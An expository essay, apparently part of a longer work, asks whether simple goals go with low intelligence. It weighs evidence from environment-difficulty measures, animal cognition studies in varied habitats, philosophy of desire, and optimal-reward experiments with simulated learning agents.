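Hernández-Orallo proposes grading environments by how complex a policy must be to do well in them. The simplest measure is the length of the shortest best policy, but this can mislead if a much shorter policy does nearly as well. In his illustration, the best policy has a complexity of 30, but some policies with a complexity of 14 score almost as high. He therefore allows a tolerance, and estimates the ability at which an agent has an even chance of coming within, say, 25 per cent of the best score.

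Hernández-Orallo tried this out on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells where each cell switches on or off according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 possible rules, so specifying one takes at most 8 bits. He added agents that moved along the row and collected rewards, then measured how thousands of policies performed under four of the rules.

Other researchers had already ranked the patterns that these four rules produce, and found rule 164's the simplest and rule 110's the most complex. For agents, however, rule 164 was the hardest of the four at 25 per cent tolerance, and the second hardest, after rule 110, with no tolerance. An environment that looks simple from outside can evidently be harder for an agent than one that looks complicated.

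The exact grades are less reliable. When the sample grew from 1,900 policies to 9,500, the difficulty of rule 110 at 25 per cent tolerance rose from 3.10 to 8.87. Rule 164 was the hardest at that tolerance in both samples. But four rules are too few to show how often appearance and difficulty diverge in general.

This approach does not by itself separate goals from environments. Hernández-Orallo's definition of an environment includes the reward, so the grade applies to both together. To compare environments fairly, a researcher would need to grade each one with the same reward or, better, the same wide range of rewards. Otherwise an easy reward could make a demanding environment look simple.

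### Reading an animal's goals from its behaviour

The simplicity of a goal is harder to measure in animals than in programs because nobody has written down what animals want. If fitness counts as the goal, every animal has the same simple goal and there is no pattern to explain. If drives count as goals, the list is long even for fairly simple animals. Bostrom expects evolved creatures to have motives concerning food, air, temperature, energy, injury, disease, predators, reproduction and offspring. Social species may also care about loyalty, reputation and members who take more than they give.

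The two answers correspond to two kinds of goal. A revealed goal is one that an observer attributes to something because of what it reliably brings about. Even an ice crystal has one, since it spreads its own structure. An internal goal is one that the agent represents in its own model of the world. A dog has the revealed goal of spreading its genes, while getting the food in its bowl is plausibly an internal goal.

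Seth describes how easily observers can confuse revealed goals with internal ones. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz grouped a mother duck's various behaviours towards her ducklings as parenting. He later found that quite different stimuli triggered each one. The behaviours had the ducklings in common only from an observer's point of view. Parenting is a reasonable revealed goal for the duck, but it may not correspond to any single internal goal.

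Observers can also mistake the complexity of an animal's surroundings for the complexity of its goal. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, the social scientist Herbert Simon describes an ant making its way home across a beach. It climbs a small dune at an angle, goes round a pebble and changes direction repeatedly, so its path is irregular and hard to describe. But the ant knows only roughly where home is, and deals with each obstacle as it meets it. Simon concludes that the path's complexity comes from the beach, and that another small creature with the same home might take much the same route.

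Simon then suggests that people are simple in the same way. He is inclined to count a person's memory as part of the environment rather than the person. On that view, an ambition learned from a teacher might count as part of the environment, though most people would call it one of the person's goals. The complexity of human goals therefore depends partly on where an observer draws the line between a person and the environment.

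Successful behaviour can contain far more information about the environment than it takes to state the goal. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers a goal for which almost every environment has exactly one best policy, and each policy is best in an equal share of environments. With *n* situations and *m* possible actions in each, the best policy provides *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about the environment. For 100 situations and four actions, that is 200 bits, even if the goal takes only a few bits to state. Real environments rarely meet these conditions exactly, but an observer who treats a successful animal's whole pattern of behaviour as its goal will count some information about the environment as part of the goal.

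Armstrong and Mindermann show how far such an observer can go wrong. If the observer assumes a reward of one point for each move the ant actually makes and nothing for any other, the ant looks like a perfect maximiser of a goal as complex as its path. If the observer instead assumes that the ant would take the same path whatever its reward, its behaviour fits having no goal at all. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because both explanations are among the simplest that fit the behaviour.

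If the ant walked straight home after being moved to a smooth floor, that would suggest its earlier detours came from the terrain rather than from its goal. But this inference assumes that the ant is reasonably good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that without some such assumption, no amount of observation can reveal an agent's goal. Biologists can usually base one on evidence such as what an animal's senses can detect and what its ancestors needed to survive.

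These mistakes could create part of the link between simple goals and low intelligence. In the original table of 100 agents, the environment accounted for the whole 36-point gap. Suppose an observer judges goals by the complexity of behaviour, and behaviour is complex only in complex environments. The observer would then think that the 10 agents with simple goals in complex environments had complex goals, and that the 10 with complex goals in simple environments had simple ones. The gap would grow from 36 points to 60, and the two mixed cells, which hold 20 agents between them, would appear empty.

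## Evidence from animals in simple and complex habitats

Comparing animals that have similar goals but live in different habitats can help separate the effects of goals from those of surroundings. If such animals differ in intelligence, their goals are unlikely to be the reason. Biologists have made many such comparisons, often to test the environmental complexity thesis from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's 1996 book *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature*. The thesis is that the function of cognition is to help an organism deal with complexity in its environment.

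Cognition is broader than intelligence and covers any gathering, storing and processing of information, so even a jellyfish that reacts to touch has some cognition. Godfrey-Smith uses "complexity" to mean variety. A complex environment has many different states, which change from place to place or hour to hour. Only variety in the organism's effective environment counts, so the differences between pebbles on a beach add no complexity for a gull flying overhead.

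### Sensing in bacteria

Bacteria suit a first test because their goals seem to differ little between species. Their signalling proteins detect changes outside the cell, pass the information inward and trigger a response. In *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition*, Lyon (2017) notes that microbiologists already treat the number of these proteins as a sign of how complex a species' environment is. Lyon uses certain signalling systems as a proxy for complex behaviour and finds support for Godfrey-Smith's thesis, but warns that the raw number of proteins is not always a reliable guide.

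*Evolutionary Principles of Bacterial Signaling Capacity and Complexity* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) traces these proteins through the family tree of one large group of bacteria, the Campylobacterota. The oldest branches live only at hot vents on the deep-sea floor. Later branches spread through the oceans and into water on land, and some of their descendants settled inside animals. The vent specialists and the species that live in hosts have about ten or fewer of one common type of sensor, while the free-living generalists have up to 79. As lineages moved into more varied habitats, they acquired whole sets of sensing genes from other bacteria, and lineages that later specialised lost them. One group that lives fixed in place has no genes for swimming or steering.

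Genome size complicates this result. *A census of membrane-bound and intracellular signal transduction proteins in bacteria* shows that the number of signalling proteins grows roughly as the square of genome size, so a species with twice as much DNA tends to have about four times as many. The largest genomes that Mo and colleagues studied are 2.5 times the size of the smallest, so by this rule they would have about six times as many signalling proteins. But a demanding niche may itself favour a larger genome, in which case the niche has its effect partly through genome size.

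The bacteria therefore fit the thesis fairly well, but they are mostly evidence about sensing. A cell with 79 sensors might still respond to each signal with a fixed reaction, and would then handle anything unfamiliar no better than its simpler relatives.

### When information is worth its cost

Variety alone doesn't guarantee that senses or brains will evolve, because an animal can often manage without information. Poison, for example, protects an animal whether or not it notices a predator, but the animal has to keep making the poison even when no predator is near.

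Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, built a mathematical model of this choice. Their main example is a jellyfish that can either flee or carry on as it was. The inputs are the chance that a predator is present, the payoff from each action in each situation, and the energy that a sensor uses. A jellyfish with a sensor flees when the signal passes some threshold. A jellyfish without one swims hard all the time, which protects it but wastes energy. The sensor is worth having if

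(1 − *f*) × *W* − *m* × *D* > cost of the sensor,

where *f* is the share of safe moments in which the jellyfish flees by mistake and *m* is the share of predators it misses. *W* is the average loss from always fleeing, and *D* is the average loss from never reacting to predators.

Suppose predators are near a quarter of the time, a needless escape lowers the jellyfish's fitness by 8 points, and a missed predator lowers it by 40. Then *W* is 0.75 × 8 = 6 and *D* is 0.25 × 40 = 10. A sensor that misses one predator in ten and gives a false alarm in a third of safe moments saves 4 points by preventing needless escapes and loses 1 through missed predators, so it is worth having if the sensor itself uses less than 3 points. If a missed predator lowers fitness by 160 points instead, the same sensor saves 4 points and loses 4, so the jellyfish would gain nothing from it even if the sensor itself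 used none.

Turner and colleagues define complexity as *W* divided by *D*, which is 0.6 in the first case and 0.15 in the second. When the ratio is close to 1, the two mistakes are about equally harmful, and the animal benefits from telling danger from safety. When it is close to 0, which they call regularity, one mistake is so much worse than the other that constant protection is usually better. Their "complexity" therefore depends on how much each mistake harms the animal as well as on how much its surroundings vary.

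High complexity favours cognition only if the animal also has reliable cues. Suppose the jellyfish has a useless sensor that makes it stop fleeing half the time, whether or not a predator is near. In the first case it would save 3 points and lose 5. A varied world that gave no warning of danger would favour poison or a shell over cognition. The animal also doesn't have to weigh its cues evenly. A jellyfish with a poor sensor can compensate by fleeing at the faintest touch, which causes many false alarms but few fatal misses.

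History also matters in this model. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, predators become deadlier after sensors have started to evolve, and complexity falls from 0.86 to 0.43. Lineages that already have good sensors evolve better ones, because mistakes are now more harmful, while those with poor sensors lose them and return to fleeing constantly. Two lineages with the same goals could therefore live in the same habitat today and differ greatly in cognition.

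The jellyfish has the same goals throughout, to survive and to save energy, so a change in the environment can create or remove cognition without any change of goal. But the model covers a single yes-or-no decision by an animal that doesn't learn. Biologists have to test real animals to find out how much the environment affects learning and memory.

### Fish in rock pools and bare tanks

Gobies are small fish that live on the bottom, some in rock pools and others off sandy beaches. When the tide goes out, a rock-pool goby needs to be in a pool that holds water, while a sand goby can move out with the sea. White and Brown (2014), in *A comparison of spatial learning and memory capabilities in intertidal gobies*, put both kinds on an artificial shore with four pools. At low tide the rock-pool species were in the deepest pool in about 95 per cent of trials, compared with about 10 per cent for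 the sand species.

The gap is very large, but memory may not explain all of it. A fish choosing among the four pools at random would be in the deepest one about 25 per cent of the time, and the sand gobies were there less often than that. They kept following the tide out even after it had stranded them repeatedly. This habit works well on an open beach, so perhaps they never looked for a pool.

A maze gives a fairer comparison because every fish seeks the same reward. In *Cue choice and spatial learning ability are affected by habitat complexity*, White and Brown (2015) trained gobies to find the rewarded arm of a T-shaped maze. The rock-pool species learned much faster and made fewer errors than the sand species. The rock-pool species used both landmarks and the direction of the turn, while the sand species relied mainly on the direction.

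These were still different species, which could differ for reasons unrelated to rocks and sand. Their scores also can't show whether the fish inherited the skill or gained it from experience. Klinke and Brown (2026), in *Simple life, simple minds?*, review experiments that deal with both problems by raising fish of one species in different surroundings. In one, researchers collected young gobies from rock pools and raised them in tanks that resembled rock pools, seagrass or bare sand. The fish from the rock-pool tanks learned a spatial task fastest. All the gobies had started life in rock pools, so the difference probably came from the tanks.

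The table counts the experiments in the review that compared fish of the same species from tanks with more and less physical structure, such as plants, rocks and pipes.

| Skill | Experiments | Better with more structure | No difference | Worse with more structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning or remembering places | 13 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Linking a cue with a reward or a danger | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
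| Adjusting when the rule changes | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Holding back an impulse | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

More structure usually improves memory for places, the skill one would expect it to exercise. Its effect on other skills is much less consistent. In two studies of self-control in wild fish, western mosquitofish and a Lake Tanganyika cichlid from more complex habitats did worse than those from simpler ones. Klinke and Brown conclude that natural selection, too, seems to improve particular skills rather than intelligence in general.

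A count like this leaves out the size of each effect, and experiments that find no effect are less likely to be published. Some experiments also changed more than one thing. In a guppy experiment, for example, the fish in bare tanks lived alone while the others had company. A bare tank is also simpler than almost any natural habitat, so plants and rocks may help partly by preventing the harm of living in an empty tank. The benefit can also be temporary. Young Atlantic salmon grew larger brains in trays with added structure, but the difference disappeared after they moved to bare tanks.

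These experiments have a major advantage over studies in the wild because the fish didn't choose where to live. When researchers gave convict cichlids a choice, the dominant fish took the complex patches and defended them, leaving the open water to their subordinates. If dominant fish also learned faster, researchers surveying wild cichlids would see faster learning in complex habitats even if the habitats didn't cause it.

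### Chickadees in harsh and mild winters

Studies of chickadees show more about the effects of evolution over many generations than raising fish in tanks, which shows how experience affects an animal within its lifetime. Chickadees are small North American birds that stay in the same area all year. They hide thousands of food items from late summer onwards and find them again in winter, partly from memory. All chickadees need to eat in winter, but forgetting where a seed is hidden does more harm where winters are long, cold and snowy.

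In 2002 Vladimir Pravosudov and Nicola Clayton compared black-capped chickadees from Alaska and Colorado. The Alaskan birds hid about twice as many sunflower seeds and needed about a quarter as many tries to find each one, according to the Geophysical Institute's *Alaska chickadees outsmart their Colorado cousins*. The two groups were about equally good at learning to associate a colour with food, so the Alaskan birds were not better at everything.

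Two populations can differ by chance, so later studies extended the comparison to ten. Birds from harsher winters had a larger hippocampus, a brain region that supports spatial memory, with more neurons. Pravosudov, Roth and colleagues, in *Environmental Influences on Spatial Memory and the Hippocampus in Food-Caching Chickadees*, report that this held regardless of differences in day length. A related species shows the same contrast within 10 kilometres. Freas, LaDage and colleagues (2012), in *Elevation-related differences in memory and the hippocampus in mountain chickadees, Poecile gambeli*, found large differences in memory between birds from high and low elevations on the same mountains. *Absence of population structure across elevational gradients despite large phenotypic variation* reports that these birds do not form genetically separate populations, so a long separate ancestry is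 unlikely to explain the difference.

To separate inheritance from experience, researchers took black-capped chickadee nestlings from Alaska and Kansas at ten days old, while their eyes were still closed, and raised them by hand in identical conditions. *Variation in memory and the hippocampus across populations from different climates* (2012) reports that the Alaskan birds still had better spatial memory and more neurons in the hippocampus, and that neuron numbers closely matched those of wild birds from the same places. The volume of the hippocampus differs greatly between the wild populations, but it did not differ between the hand-raised groups. Experience therefore seems to affect the volume much more than the number of neurons.

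The advantage may extend beyond memory for places to problem solving, which matters more for a claim about intelligence than the seed-finding scores do. Roth, LaDage and Pravosudov (2010), in *Learning capabilities enhanced in harsh environments*, used the same approach to study how chickadees from the far north and south of the range respond to new things and solve problems. Pravosudov and colleagues report that hand-raised Alaskan birds were better at solving unfamiliar problems.

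Ten days in the nest, and the time in the egg before that, could still have made some difference. Pravosudov and colleagues note that nobody had tested for effects of hormones in the yolk or of early changes in how genes operate. Later work has strengthened the case for inheritance. Mountain chickadees' scores on a spatial memory task are associated with variation in their genomes, according to *The heritability of spatial memory and caching behaviour in a food-storing bird*.

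The birds' goals also differ slightly. Chickadees from harsh climates hide more food than those from mild climates, even when both live in the same laboratory. *What's in a mate?* takes this to suggest that they inherit a stronger urge to hide food. Hard winters may have favoured both this urge and better memory. That is more likely than the urge improving memory through practice, which would be an effect of the goal, because the differences in memory remained when researchers severely limited how much food the birds could hide. If so, climate is a confounder on a small scale, although the Alaskan birds' urge is only stronger and no more complex.

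Harsh conditions don't have this effect on every bird. Hermer, Murphy and colleagues (2021), in *Great tits who remember more accurately have difficulty forgetting*, compared great tits from high and low elevations and found that harshness did not explain the differences in their memory. Great tits don't hoard food. A cold mountain demands a good memory only if an animal survives the winter by remembering things, so the effective environments of a great tit and a chickadee can differ even in the same wood.

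### Lizards in changeable climates

De Meester, Van Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Learning with lacertids*, tested 13 species from one family of lizards, with 8 to 71 animals per species. They found signs that species from changeable climates do worse on tests of flexibility, the opposite of what we would expect if varied surroundings favour intelligence.

Each lizard faced up to five tasks. It had to reach over the clear wall of a dish to get a mealworm instead of biting at the wall, push the lid off a similar dish, and slide open a door to leave a box. It also had to learn which of two shelters was safe from a simulated predator, and then learn that the safe shelter had changed. Performance differed widely between species. One species removed the lid in 61 per cent of trials, while three others never did.

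Lizards from wetter places, which tend to have denser vegetation, did no better on any task. Rainfall is a crude measure of habitat complexity, though, because it leaves out rocks, walls and the layout of branches. Lizards from places where the vegetation changed more over the year succeeded less often with the clear dish and took longer over it. Each extra unit of seasonal variation was associated with about 24 more seconds on this task (95 per cent interval 7 to 41 seconds).

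The evidence that they were also less flexible learners is weaker. Only 11 per cent of all the lizards learned both the first safe shelter and the switch. The estimated effect of seasonal rainfall on learning both was −7.84, with a 95 per cent interval from −18.03 to 0.66. De Meester and colleagues report this effect as significant, but the interval includes zero, so the result fails one of their two conditions for statistical significance.

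The study also had 12 measures of performance and three of seasonal variation, which makes 36 possible links. Only three passed the usual 5 per cent threshold, and about two would be expected to pass by chance even if none were real. One species, *Eremias brenchleyi*, had both a highly variable habitat and the worst scores with the clear dish, so it may account for much of the trend. In *Digest*, a commentary on the study, Ashton and Baeckens (2022) infer that unpredictable environments can hold back the evolution of cognitive ability. The data are consistent with this but don't support it strongly.

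There are still good reasons why the result might be true. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and an animal that regularly goes short of food may do better to use its energy for growth or eggs. Most of these lizards also become inactive during cold winters or the worst summer heat. Like poison, this response needs little thought. It removes much of the changing climate from a lizard's effective environment, so weather records could make the animal's life look more complex than it is.

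Comparisons within one lizard species are mixed too. De Meester and colleagues cite earlier work in which Aegean wall lizards from more complex habitats were better at spatial learning than others. But wall lizards from an island with strongly seasonal food were worse at reversal learning than mainland ones.

### Diet, brain size and self-control

The studies so far barely test the original suspicion that narrow wants go with limited minds, because they mostly compare animals with similar wants. The nearest evidence comes from comparisons of diet. In *The evolution of self-control* (2014), Evan MacLean and colleagues tested 36 species of mammals and birds. In one task, an animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenters then switched to a transparent tube, and the animal had to go round to the end instead of reaching straight for the visible food. Species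 with larger brains tended to do better. Among primates, species that ate a wider range of foods also tended to do better, but social group size did not predict scores.

An animal with a specialised diet has both a narrow want and a simple niche, so the result on diet doesn't establish that wanting more things makes an animal smarter. A monkey that lives on the leaves of a few common trees wants few kinds of food, and that food is easy to find and stays still. A monkey that eats fruit, insects and eggs wants more kinds, but it also has to keep track of which trees have ripe fruit, catch things that move and get through shells. The second monkey's better self-control could come from either difference. It could also be a cause of the varied diet, since a cleverer animal can get at more kinds of food.

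What an animal eats, like the path of Simon's ant, depends on its surroundings as well as its goal. An animal may eat only leaves because nothing else is within reach.

Comparing more species doesn't remove this difficulty, and it adds another, because related species resemble one another partly through shared ancestry. Suppose ten leaf-eating species with small brains all descend from one ancestor, and ten fruit-eating species with large brains descend from another. Diet and brain size go together in all 20 species, but the link may have arisen only once, when the two ancestors diverged. Biologists, including De Meester and colleagues in their lizard study, allow for this by using a family tree to estimate how similar two species should be through inheritance alone. This corrects for ancestry, but diet and niche remain as closely linked as before.

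Comparisons between species can be misleading, as studies of fish show. Klinke and Brown report that cichlid species from rocky or weedy parts of the African lakes tend to have larger brains for their body size than those from sand or open water. But a recent study of individuals within ten cichlid species found the opposite, with those from simpler habitats having brains up to 27 per cent larger. Whatever causes the trend between species evidently doesn't affect individual fish in the same way.

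Brain size is also a poor measure of what an animal can do. The hand-raised Alaskan chickadees remembered better than the Kansas birds without having a larger hippocampus. Captivity shrinks the hippocampus of wild-caught birds by about 30 per cent. Whole-brain size can also hide differences between brain regions. White and Brown (2015), in *Microhabitat use affects brain size and structure in intertidal gobies*, suggest that rock-pool gobies invest more in a region that supports spatial learning, while sand gobies have a greater need for sharp vision. In 2016, Can Kabadayi and colleagues gave the transparent-tube task to ravens, which did as well as great apes despite having far smaller brains.

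Even the link between diet and brain size depends partly on whose measurements one uses. In *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates* (2017), Powell, Isler and Barton repeated the usual analyses with two large datasets. In both, brain size was associated with diet but hardly at all with group size. But many of the results differed between the datasets, even when both covered the same species and possible causes.

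Behavioural tests avoid the problem of brain size, but differences between species in body shape, strength and motivation can distort the results. Among the lizards, larger animals tended to be better at removing the lid but were slower to leave the box. *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?* describes a similar problem in early research on food-hoarding birds, where differences in body form confounded comparisons between species. Researchers made more progress once they compared populations of the same species. *Adding the neuro to cognition* calls the evidence that food-storing species have better spatial memory than non-storing ones equivocal.

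To separate the effects of narrow goals from those of simple niches, biologists would need to compare specialists whose one food is hard to get with generalists whose many foods are easy to get. Mosquitoes that specialise in biting humans come close to being such specialists. Turner and colleagues note that they reliably detect human odour and tend strongly to attack when they smell it, while their less selective relatives feed on anything from cattle to birds. Here the narrower diet goes with more specialised senses. But nobody would call these mosquitoes intelligent, and following a smell to a warm body may not need much intelligence. A better test would be a predator that eats only one kind of prey, if that prey is scarce, wary and able to learn.

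## Why complex environments also produce complex motivations

The fish and chickadee experiments suggest that a demanding environment can make animals more intelligent, at least in particular skills. *Complex brains allow functioning in a complex environment by using information* (Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, 2025) makes the general claim that a complex environment selects for a complex brain. But to be a confounder, the environment must also affect goals.

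There is less evidence about goals. The Alaskan chickadees have a stronger urge to hide food than birds from milder places, but not a more complex one. Philosophers have tried to work out when natural selection would favour more flexible motivation, and computer scientists have searched for the goals that make simulated animals fittest.

### From drives to preferences

In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), the philosopher Kim Sterelny builds on Godfrey-Smith's environmental complexity thesis to explain how beliefs and desires could have evolved. As Spurrett (2015) explains in *The Natural History of Desire*, Sterelny starts with an animal that has one fixed response to one cue, such as a cockroach that runs when its sensory hairs detect a puff of air. Such a response works well in what Sterelny calls a transparent environment, where simple cues reliably indicate what matters to the animal.

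In many environments, a single cue can mislead. Some predators imitate the flashes that fireflies use to find mates, and eat the fireflies that approach. An animal in such an environment does better if it combines several cues and can respond in more than one way. A reed warbler judging whether a cuckoo has laid an egg in its nest takes account of the egg's size and colour, when it appeared and whether a cuckoo has been nearby. As these abilities become more elaborate, they can produce states that resemble beliefs, because the states track how things are without being tied to any one response.

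Sterelny denies that the same argument works for desires. Natural selection doesn't favor deception between the parts of one body, so it should make internal signals of thirst or cold more and more reliable. An animal can then act on these signals, or drives, directly. If two drives conflict, a built-in order of priority can determine which one the animal acts on. A preference, in Sterelny's sense, is more demanding because the animal has to represent a state of the outside world and plan how to bring it about. Preferences let an animal learn new wants, rank them and choose efficiently among many actions, but he thinks few species besides hominids have preferences.

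If Sterelny is right, a complex environment could make an animal much cleverer without changing its drives. Environmental complexity would then be a weak confounder for most animals.

Spurrett replies that signals inside the body are often ambiguous even without deception. Calorie-free sweeteners, for example, set off the receptors for sugar. The human nose has about eight cold receptors for every warm one, while the lips have almost no cold receptors, so the brain has to combine many uneven signals to judge temperature. Even an animal that knew its needs perfectly would have to decide how to meet them. A cold animal can shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer, and the best choice may depend on where the others are and whether there is a predator on the way.

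A fixed order of priority can work in simple cases. A sea slug would eat its own eggs, but while laying them it releases a hormone that suppresses feeding, so it never has to weigh eggs against food. But Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, points out that a strict ranking rules out trade-offs. An animal that always put water before food would leave a rich meal for a single drop of water. Rats can make trade-offs. In an experiment by Shizgal and Conover, rats choosing between a sugar solution and electrical stimulation of the brain took account of what they would miss by choosing either one.

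Spurrett uses "preference" more broadly than Sterelny, to mean any internal state that represents how valuable an action or situation is. An animal needn't represent a goal to have preferences in this sense, so many animals, including some insects, could have them. Spurrett expects selection to favour preferences when the environment varies in ways that matter to the animal, and when the animal has many possible actions with different benefits and drawbacks.

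Specifying trade-offs between drives usually takes more information than ranking them. Ten drives can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, so specifying one ranking takes about 22 bits. Exchange rates between the same ten drives require nine numbers, or 63 bits if each number takes 7 bits, and more if the rates change as the animal gets hungrier. Spurrett's argument therefore connects complex environments with more complex goals, but the increase is modest, and the animal still has the same ten drives.

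Learning can add new motivations. Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, doubts there is a sharp line between drives and preferences, partly because quite simple learning gives animals new wants. An animal that regularly passes a landmark on its way to food comes to value the landmark itself, and will learn other behaviour to reach it, even when no food follows. A varied habitat contains more landmarks, sounds and companions that an animal could come to value in this way.

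Learning by association may be the most direct route from a complex environment to complex goals, since it needs no change in inherited drives. But it requires intelligence. An animal that couldn't learn associations would gain no new wants even in the richest habitat, so part of the link between complex goals and intelligence would come from intelligence producing the goals. Intelligence may also depend on goals. Spurrett argues in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds* that representing the world isn't worthwhile for an animal unless it also has some way to prioritize its actions.

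### When representing a goal saves effort

The philosopher Armin Schulz gives a different reason why animals might come to represent their goals. An animal that relies on reflexes needs a suitable response to every situation that matters, while one that represents a goal can work out the response. In *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, Schulz accepts that working it out is slower and takes more attention. But the animal doesn't have to maintain a large table of responses, and it can adjust more easily when its environment changes.

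Suppose a monkey knows ten fruit trees, and each tree is at one of five stages of ripeness. There are 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, possible combinations. A complete table of responses would need an entry for each one, but a monkey with the goal of reaching the ripest tree only has to compare ten trees. If a disease made the ripest fruit inedible, this monkey could change one rule instead of millions of entries.

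Schulz expects the arrangement to be advantageous when a good response depends on many cues, changes fairly often and is easy to compute. His example is a great ape choosing which coalition to join. Many cues are relevant, and they change as the group changes, but the ape may be able to decide by considering little more than the coalition's size and its own rank. Schulz made a similar argument in *The benefits of rule following* (2013), where he also objected that Sterelny hadn't made the relative advantages of drives and desires clear enough.

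The saving is hard to measure. A reviewer of Schulz's *Efficient Cognition* objects that a reflex-driven animal doesn't store a table and consult it. Its reflexes use resources, but Schulz doesn't explain how to compare these with the resources needed to store and use representations. The monkey example has the same weakness, because a habit of climbing towards the strongest smell of fruit might do nearly as well as either the table or the goal.

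Even if Schulz is right about the saving, the goals that animals come to represent in complex environments could be simple. "Reach the ripest tree" is far shorter than the table it replaces. Sterelny likewise counts needing fewer motivational states as an advantage of preferences. Both arguments make it more likely that an animal in a complex environment has internal goals, but neither shows that those goals take much information to state.

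### Searching for the best reward

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Singh, Lewis and Barto proposed a way to study which goals evolution would favour. They treated the reward in reinforcement learning as something selection builds into a creature, and asked which reward would make the creature fittest. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) describes the method in detail.

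The experimenter first chooses a measure of fitness, such as the amount eaten in a lifetime, along with a set of environments and a learning program with fixed abilities. The program then lives out many simulated lives in these environments with one candidate reward, and the experimenter records its average fitness. After repeating this with many other candidates, the experimenter keeps the reward that led to the highest average. In symbols, the best reward is

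*r*\* = arg max *E*[*F*(*h*)],

where *h* is the full record of a life spent pursuing the reward *r* in a randomly chosen environment, *F* is the fitness of that life and *E* is the average over lives and environments. Fitness is the objective here, because the search applies it from outside. The program acts only to gain reward. One of the candidates always rewards exactly what fitness measures, so the search can also reveal whether the goal ought to match the objective.

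In one experiment, a simulated bird lives on nine squares, which walls divide into three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and the bird can't see it from any other square. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird's fitness is the number of worms it eats in 10,000 steps.

The bird learns a model of this world and can plan as far ahead as it needs to. But the model represents the state of the world using only the bird's current observation, so it has no record of which corridors the bird has already searched.

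Each candidate reward combines a term for eating with a bonus for novelty. If the bird last took an action in a given square *c* steps ago, the bonus for taking it again there is 1 − 1/*c*. The bonus is 0 if the bird took that action there on the previous step, and 0.9 if it last did so ten steps ago. The table gives average results over 200 lives.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
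|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best combination found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

When rewarded only for eating, the bird did far worse than one that moved at random. Its model wrongly predicted food in places where it had eaten before, so it got stuck and usually ate about one worm in its life. The best reward gave novelty nearly seven times as much weight as eating. The bird still made the same false predictions, but the novelty bonus was large enough to keep it searching one corridor after another.

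Singh and colleagues found something like play in another experiment, where the food was in boxes. The best of 54,000 reward functions made opening a box more attractive to a hungry agent than most other things it could do. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The agent still practised finding and opening them, and was ready when food appeared.

The bird's best goal was more complex than its objective, even though its world had only nine squares. An environment therefore doesn't have to be complex for extra motives to help. The bird needed them because it couldn't represent one important fact about its world.

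The search was less open-ended than natural selection. Singh and colleagues expected systematic exploration to help, so they included the novelty bonus, and the search only had to find the best weight for it. The experiment shows that a second motive can be extremely useful, but it doesn't show how easily evolution would produce one.

### Planning further ahead

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, used the same corridors to test how the value of extra motives depends on ability. This time the bird could always see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. From the worst position, it had to look eight steps ahead to find a way to eat the worm.

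Suppose a bird that plans three steps ahead is six steps from a worm. None of its plans leads to food. If eating is its only reward, all of its actions look equally good and it moves at random. A novelty bonus makes it search systematically until it comes within three steps of the worm.

Sorg and colleagues found the best combination of the two rewards for each planning depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0 the bird didn't plan and acted at random whatever its reward, so the bonus made no difference. At depth 8 or more, the reward for eating was enough by itself to produce the best possible behaviour. At the depths in between, the bonus helped a lot. In some cases a bird with the bonus did at least as well as a bird that planned two steps further without it.

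They suggest that other limits on ability will often show the same pattern, with extra rewards helping most at some intermediate level. They also repeated the hidden-worm experiment to compare the bird with a more capable planner that remembered where it had looked since its last meal. The bird with the novelty bonus ate about one worm every 13 steps, and the planner ate about one every 9. The bonus made up for much, but not all, of the missing memory.

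In two further experiments, the bird's model couldn't represent some feature of the world correctly. One world had a dark room in which the bird couldn't tell two squares apart, and the other had a fan that blew the bird away from the worm. The best rewards in both worlds included a strong penalty for going where the model's predictions kept failing, so the bird learned to take a longer route around those places. The penalty's weights were almost identical (−0.963 and −0.975), and the best reward from each world also worked well in the other.

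Two environments with different hazards favoured nearly the same goals in the same limited learner. This suggests that which goals are useful can depend more on the agent's limitations than on the details of its environment. But the two environments were about equally complex, so comparing them doesn't show which goals a much more complex one would favour.

Extra rewards are also only one remedy for limited planning. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011) note in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* that designers more often give the agent a way to estimate how promising a situation is at the point where its planning stops. A better estimate could help an agent without changing its goal. Still, the reward method has been applied beyond tiny grids. In *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Guo, Singh and colleagues (2016) developed a way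 to learn reward bonuses for a planner that plays Atari video games.

### Complex motives as a substitute for intelligence

Animals may have some of their motives for the same reason as the bird. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an agent with a full understanding of the world would do best to care only about its expected number of descendants. An agent with less understanding does better if it also values intermediate things such as eating and sex. Curiosity could help in the same way. Hungry rats will sometimes explore a new place instead of eating, and monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window.

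If so, limited intelligence can favour complex goals, the opposite of the pattern among familiar agents. Among agents living in the bird's corridors, those that can't plan gain nothing from extra motives. Those that plan a few steps ahead need curiosity as well as hunger. The best planners need only hunger, because they can work out when searching will lead to food. Simple goals would therefore be good enough for both the least and the most intelligent agents.

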